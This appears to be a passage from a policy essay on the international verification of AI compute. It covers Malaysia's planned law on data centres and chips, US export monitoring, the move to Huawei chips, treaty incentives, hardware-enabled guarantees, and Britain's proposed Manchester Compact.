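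### Malaysia's planned law

US pressure has already changed Malaysian law, and Malaysia may soon go further. On 12 November 2026, a week before the American rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. The law would require companies that wanted to build a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

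The law would fill a large gap. Malaysia requires permits for American AI chips that leave the country, but *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that importing them requires no licence. A government that records only departures can't work out how many chips should be in a building. If Malaysia also recorded arrivals, an inspector could subtract departures from arrivals and compare the result with a count of the chips there.

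This is good evidence that monitoring by one state can lead to laws that a treaty could use. Malaysia introduced its export permits under American pressure, and Johari announced the new plan amid renewed questions about chips going to China. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also presents the American restrictions as a chance for the region to tighten its oversight.

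But Malaysia is only considering the law, and the disclosures Johari listed do not include customers. Malaysian data centres don't have to say who their end users are, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit ran Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba inside a data centre owned by Malaysia's YTL. A form that named only the building's owner would have left out both Megaspeed and Alibaba.

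Johari's purpose also differs from Washington's. He wants chips under US restrictions to stay in Malaysia for domestic use, and he said he could see no law that would let him investigate a company that bought GPUs for its own data centres. The November 2026 rule mainly concerns who rents the chips. Malaysia's law might therefore be more useful to a treaty that counted chips than to the United States.

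That could change if Malaysian officials spend most of their time enforcing American lists. Tan reported on 24 November that the government was preparing an advisory for data centre operators about the companies the United States had just blacklisted. China would be unlikely to accept a system as neutral if it had mainly been used to exclude Chinese customers.

### Distrust of the tools

Even a check that works perfectly is no use to a treaty if one of the main parties refuses to allow it. Signal-delay checks could work as well for an international agency as for the Commerce Department. But Chinese officials have so far encountered the idea as a US export condition, and they cited it when they accused Nvidia of building tracking functions into the H20 chip.

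Beijing has since told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The instruction is consistent with fear of American chips, but it also helps Chinese chipmakers, so it doesn't show how much of the problem is distrust. Having a neutral operator run the monitoring might solve the problem if fear of tracking were the whole reason, but it would not persuade a government that wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

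There is no public evidence that Washington has misused data from chip monitoring, but the discovery that American agencies had hidden antennas in UN cameras in Iraq shows the damage that such evidence could do. If a database of chip locations leaked, or was used to help American companies win contracts, many governments would probably turn against location checks of any kind.

Resentment of American inspectors could also help a treaty by giving governments a reason to want international inspectors instead. This didn't happen in the 1960s, when most buyers of American reactors preferred the American inspectors they already knew. But those inspectors were friendly and the rules were fairly stable, and few companies in Malaysia would describe US chip controls in 2026 that way.

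### The move to Chinese chips

The risk that buyers will move to chips outside US reach is easier to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which equals 23 million. By Epoch AI's figures, about a third of Huawei's chips also depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

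Chinese companies are nevertheless switching to domestic chips, which had passed 50% of China's market by July 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*). That is about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and is equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. But DeepSeek intends to use them to run finished models. Like other leading Chinese developers, it still trains its models largely on Nvidia's chips.

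Buyers outside China can't easily switch to Huawei's chips. Huawei had been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put its foreign plans aside. A data centre operator in Johor who wanted to avoid American paperwork would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind until at least 2030.

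Even so, 4% of Nvidia's output is a lot of computing power. A twentieth of Huawei's 2026 production, equivalent to 44,000 H100s, could in theory complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 66 days at 40% of peak speed, though it would take longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. An agreement to limit runs of that size could cover almost all the world's chips and still fail if it missed these Huawei chips.

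Satellite images would give inspectors some idea where to look. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, and estimated that it had about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Satellites can find buildings and help analysts estimate their capacity, but they can't show what a customer is training inside.

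China's move to its own chips probably has more to do with the US refusal to sell it the best chips, and with Beijing's desire for a domestic industry, than with monitoring. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own development. If the United States sold chips to China and only tracked them, Chinese companies would have much less reason to switch, though the tracking might still worry some of them. Refusing to sell chips therefore harms the prospects for universal verification more than monitoring them after sale does.

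### How much compute the United States can monitor

A simple formula gives the reach of US monitoring:

coverage = US-origin share of world compute x share of that compute under monitoring

"US-origin" here means any chip that US export law covers. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. Ninety-five are of US origin, with 70 in the United States and 25 abroad, and the other five are Chinese. Washington starts by monitoring 12 of the 25 units abroad. All these numbers are invented, as are those in the table:

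| Case | US-origin share | Share of it monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks abroad | 95% | 12.6% (12 of 95) | 12% |
| Stricter checks abroad | 95% | 21.1% (20 of 95) | 20% |
| Stricter checks, but foreign buyers replace 10 units with Chinese chips | 85% | 14.1% (12 of 85) | 12% |
| Stricter checks abroad and in the United States | 95% | 80% (76 of 95) | 76% |

Stricter checks don't increase coverage if they drive away enough buyers. In the third case, Washington still monitors four-fifths of the American chips abroad, but coverage falls back to its starting level. Checking chips in the United States adds far more coverage than either change abroad, because most of the chips are there.

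The real distribution is probably similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. These figures measure ownership rather than location, and American companies also have data centres in other countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster capacity was in the United States.

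US monitoring abroad therefore leaves out most of the computing power that universal verification would have to cover, and Huawei accounts for little of that gap. The formula also measures only what Washington learns. The same checks give Brazil no coverage until Washington shares the results.

### When a state would join

A government's decision to join a verification system also depends on several things at once. Roughly, it joins if:

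security gain + benefits > sovereignty cost + expected loss from leaked secrets + value of staying out

The expected loss is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. The next table applies this to an imaginary country that hosts data centres but makes no chips. The numbers are again invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Case | Gain + benefits | Sovereignty + leaks + staying out | Joins? |
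|---|---|---|---|
| No US monitoring | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + (0.1 x 10) + 2 = 5 | Yes |
| US monitoring, then a spying scandal | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + (0.4 x 10) + 2 = 8 | No |
| US monitoring, with Chinese chips widely on sale | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + (0.1 x 10) + 4 = 7 | No |
| US monitoring that ends for members, who also get easier access to chips | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + (0.1 x 10) + 1 = 3 | Yes |

US monitoring can change every term, and its effect on the security gain differs by country. American checks tell Malaysia nothing about what developers in California or Shanghai are doing, so a treaty would still give it new information. The United States already learns a good deal about chips in Malaysia, so a treaty would add less there. It would add much more in China, which worries American officials most and where they have the least information.

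Export controls give other countries a reason to join a treaty that could offer relief from the controls and predictable rules. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled while lenders waited for Washington to clarify its plans. Separate deals with the United States weaken the incentive to join, since a Gulf state that has already negotiated access to chips has less to gain from a general agreement.

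A country whose data centres already admit American inspectors may give up little more sovereignty by admitting international ones, and would give up less than it does now if the international inspectors replaced the Americans. China has accepted far less monitoring, so it would still give up a lot. It also has the most to lose from leaks while American export controls target it, so easing those controls would make inspections less risky.

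The biggest obstacle to universal verification may be the advantage of staying out, especially for the United States. Malaysia can't easily stay out of a system that controls access to Nvidia's chips. But monitoring lets the United States collect information from other countries without opening its own data centres, so the better it works, the less the United States needs a treaty. In the 1960s the United States had a commercial reason to hand over its reactor inspections, because rival suppliers were winning customers with lighter conditions. Chip suppliers don't yet compete in this way. If Huawei became a serious exporter, the United States might want common rules for the same reason, but by then it would have less to offer in return.

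### An international operator

Moving the checks from the Commerce Department to an international agency would address the complaint that one interested state does all the checking. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the main states would probably need such an agency. It would keep a register of powerful AI chips, and somebody would have to monitor the factories to make sure every such chip was registered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar registry, with records of each chip's movements and checks on customers.

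A factory in Taiwan would report each new chip's identity to the agency, and each sale would update the chip's recorded owner and address. The agency's landmark servers would check that the chip was responding from roughly its registered address. If it wasn't, the agency would visit the site. The Brazilian and US governments would receive the same findings.

Nobody has shown that the United States would let Taiwan's factories report to such a body, or that its staff would resist pressure from their own governments. The body's purpose could also be a problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "Compute Pause Button" that could prevent dangerous training runs worldwide, and a country that wanted only fair treatment for its data centres might not want to give anyone that power.

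One proposal that Ansari discusses would spread the power by requiring several governments to approve certain training runs, either unanimously or by majority. A unanimity rule would let the US or China block the other's training runs, while the outcome of a majority vote would depend on which governments had votes. Ansari notes that nobody has put a detailed version into practice.

### Records that stay in the host country

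Malaysia's planned disclosures suggest a less centralised system, in which the host state keeps the detailed records and an inspector sees only some of them. Each month Malaysia could publish a digital fingerprint of its chip register, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single entry but reveals nothing about the contents. An inspector could later choose 50 entries at random and visit the sites. Malaysia could use standard cryptography to prove that those entries were in the original register without showing the rest.

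This would answer much of the surveillance objection, because no foreign government would hold a complete map of Malaysian data centres. But the fingerprint shows only that the register hasn't changed, not that it was accurate to begin with. A host that earns a lot from data centres has a reason not to check them closely, so the inspector would still need independent information, such as the factories' sales figures.

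Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes regional authorities under organisations such as ASEAN, the African Union or Mercosur to check compliance, settle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. An ASEAN inspector might be stricter with Malaysia than Malaysia would be with itself, but ASEAN's members compete for the same data centres and might be lenient with one another.

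Gomes warns that without supporting institutions, hardware-based controls could give the Global South verification infrastructure that it "can use but cannot govern". His warning is about hardware-based governance in general rather than US monitoring, and it would apply equally to an international agency if a few chip-making countries had written its rules. For example, a Brazilian university might be able to prove that its training run was legal but have no vote on the rules.

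During its 2025 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, South Africa made the related argument that developing countries should help write AI rules, not merely implement them. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* notes that Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Allocating votes by computing power would therefore give the whole continent almost no say, but the countries with most of the chips might not join if every state had one vote. Two-thirds majorities, or separate approval by chip-making states and by other states, could be a compromise, but nobody has tested either for compute.

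### Hardware that anyone can inspect

Open designs would help ease the fear that chips contain hidden functions. Ansari describes proposals to use open-source security components, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, in the part of a chip that carries out the checks. Engineers in countries such as China and Brazil could then inspect the design themselves for any means of tracking or disabling the chip.

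They would then need to know that the factory had built what the design showed. Laboratories could buy chips at random and take some apart. If somebody had altered 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time:

1 - 0.99^300 = 0.95

The sample would cost $12 million at about $40,000 per chip, Epoch AI's rough price for Nvidia's B300. Treaty members could afford that, but the calculation holds only if the laboratory would recognise an altered chip. Ansari considers tampering during design, manufacture or packaging the most serious threat from a capable state, because it could affect a whole production run.

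The rest of the chip would probably stay secret, since Nvidia is unlikely to publish its most valuable designs. An open security component therefore couldn't prove that nothing is hidden elsewhere on the chip, but it would help by giving a suspicious buyer fewer places to worry about.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Other designs would let inspectors check compliance with a limit without seeing the model or the data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the kinds of claim that a verification system might support, including claims about the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of computing power in use.

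Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations. Under the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitored its work. The second processors would count operations and sign their counts, and the system would add the counts together. The inspector would learn only whether the combined total was below the limit.

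*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests a further protection. Data could be sent only when the chip's owner chose to prove something, so the regulator could not monitor or control the chip remotely. The operator of a data centre in Shanghai could then answer a question about one training run without letting anyone monitor its machines permanently. If the operator refused, the other parties could ask for an inspection.

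This approach would do the most to reduce China's losses from leaks if it worked. But on-chip metering has no working prototype, and the many chips already in use lack the extra hardware. Ansari also sees an unavoidable tension between privacy and verification. A simple yes or no gives inspectors little evidence to investigate if they suspect cheating, but the more detail they ask for, the more they learn about the developer's methods.

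Ansari argues that the hardware need only meet a standard like that of the IAEA's seals, under which a state might be able to tamper with its own chips but would probably leave evidence. That seems a sensible aim, provided inspectors can get to the chips often enough to find the evidence.

### Equal rules for American data centres

The charge of discrimination would be weakest if a data centre in Virginia faced the same checks as one in Johor. The United States could begin without a treaty, as it did with its 1967 offer to the IAEA. Ownership is concentrated enough that agreements with five companies would cover most American capacity. Military data centres would be much harder to include, and a treaty that left them out would need some way to stop companies from moving work into them.

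The United States has had domestic reporting rules before. The executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 required reports from developers on their largest training runs and from cloud companies with computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting was workable, although nobody tested whether companies with a reason to lie would report accurately.

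Even that order fell far short of equal treatment. Its cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, while the November 2026 rule requires a licence abroad at about 760 H100s when the customers are Chinese-owned. The two rules have different purposes, but the foreign threshold is more than 130 times lower. The order's revocation also shows that other countries can't rely much on American domestic rules.

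Congress is now considering new AI laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

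Any of these would make it harder to argue that the United States supervises everyone's AI except its own. The SAFE AI Act would be the most useful precedent, because it would require American companies to admit inspectors to their premises. But the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would then oversee both AI companies at home and chips abroad.

The bills would not provide full reciprocity. They mainly address whether models are dangerous, whereas US monitoring abroad mainly tracks where chips are and who uses them. American officials would also still do the checking in both places. A Malaysian company might find the burden fairer, but Malaysia would learn no more about American computing than it does now. To change that, Congress would have to let foreign or international inspectors see the results, as the 1967 offer did for nuclear plants.

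### A clause that hands over inspection rights

The United States could also include a handover to an international agency in the agreements it makes now. A chip deal with the UAE, for example, could transfer American inspection rights to such an agency once both governments recognise one. The agency would take over the visits and records, and the United States would suspend its own checks as long as the agency did this work. The reactor inspections were transferred this way, although the original agreements of the 1950s had to be amended first.

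Such a clause would require little of the United States now and would give partners some evidence that American monitoring was temporary. Its value would depend on what triggered the handover. If Washington first had to agree that the agency was good enough, it could delay the handover indefinitely. A firmer version would start the handover automatically once a certain number of countries, including China, had joined.

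AI chips go out of date within a few years, whereas reactors run for decades. If an agency took ten years to create, the clause would therefore need to cover replacement chips as well as those in the original deal. The clause also wouldn't limit American power over sales. The UAE might have international inspectors in its data centres and still have to wait for Washington to approve its next order.

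### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain may provide the next opportunity to discuss these issues. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, beneficial uses, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

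The independent checks could be a start on verification, depending on what they cover. Outside experts testing a company's model would be useful, but that is very different from inspectors counting a country's chips. Britain may also have little experience of its own to offer, since Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

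The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and India, along with Brazil and Indonesia from the American chip list. But it does not include Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where many of the disputed chips are. Britain will have to bring these countries in if it wants the compact to lead to checks on data centres.
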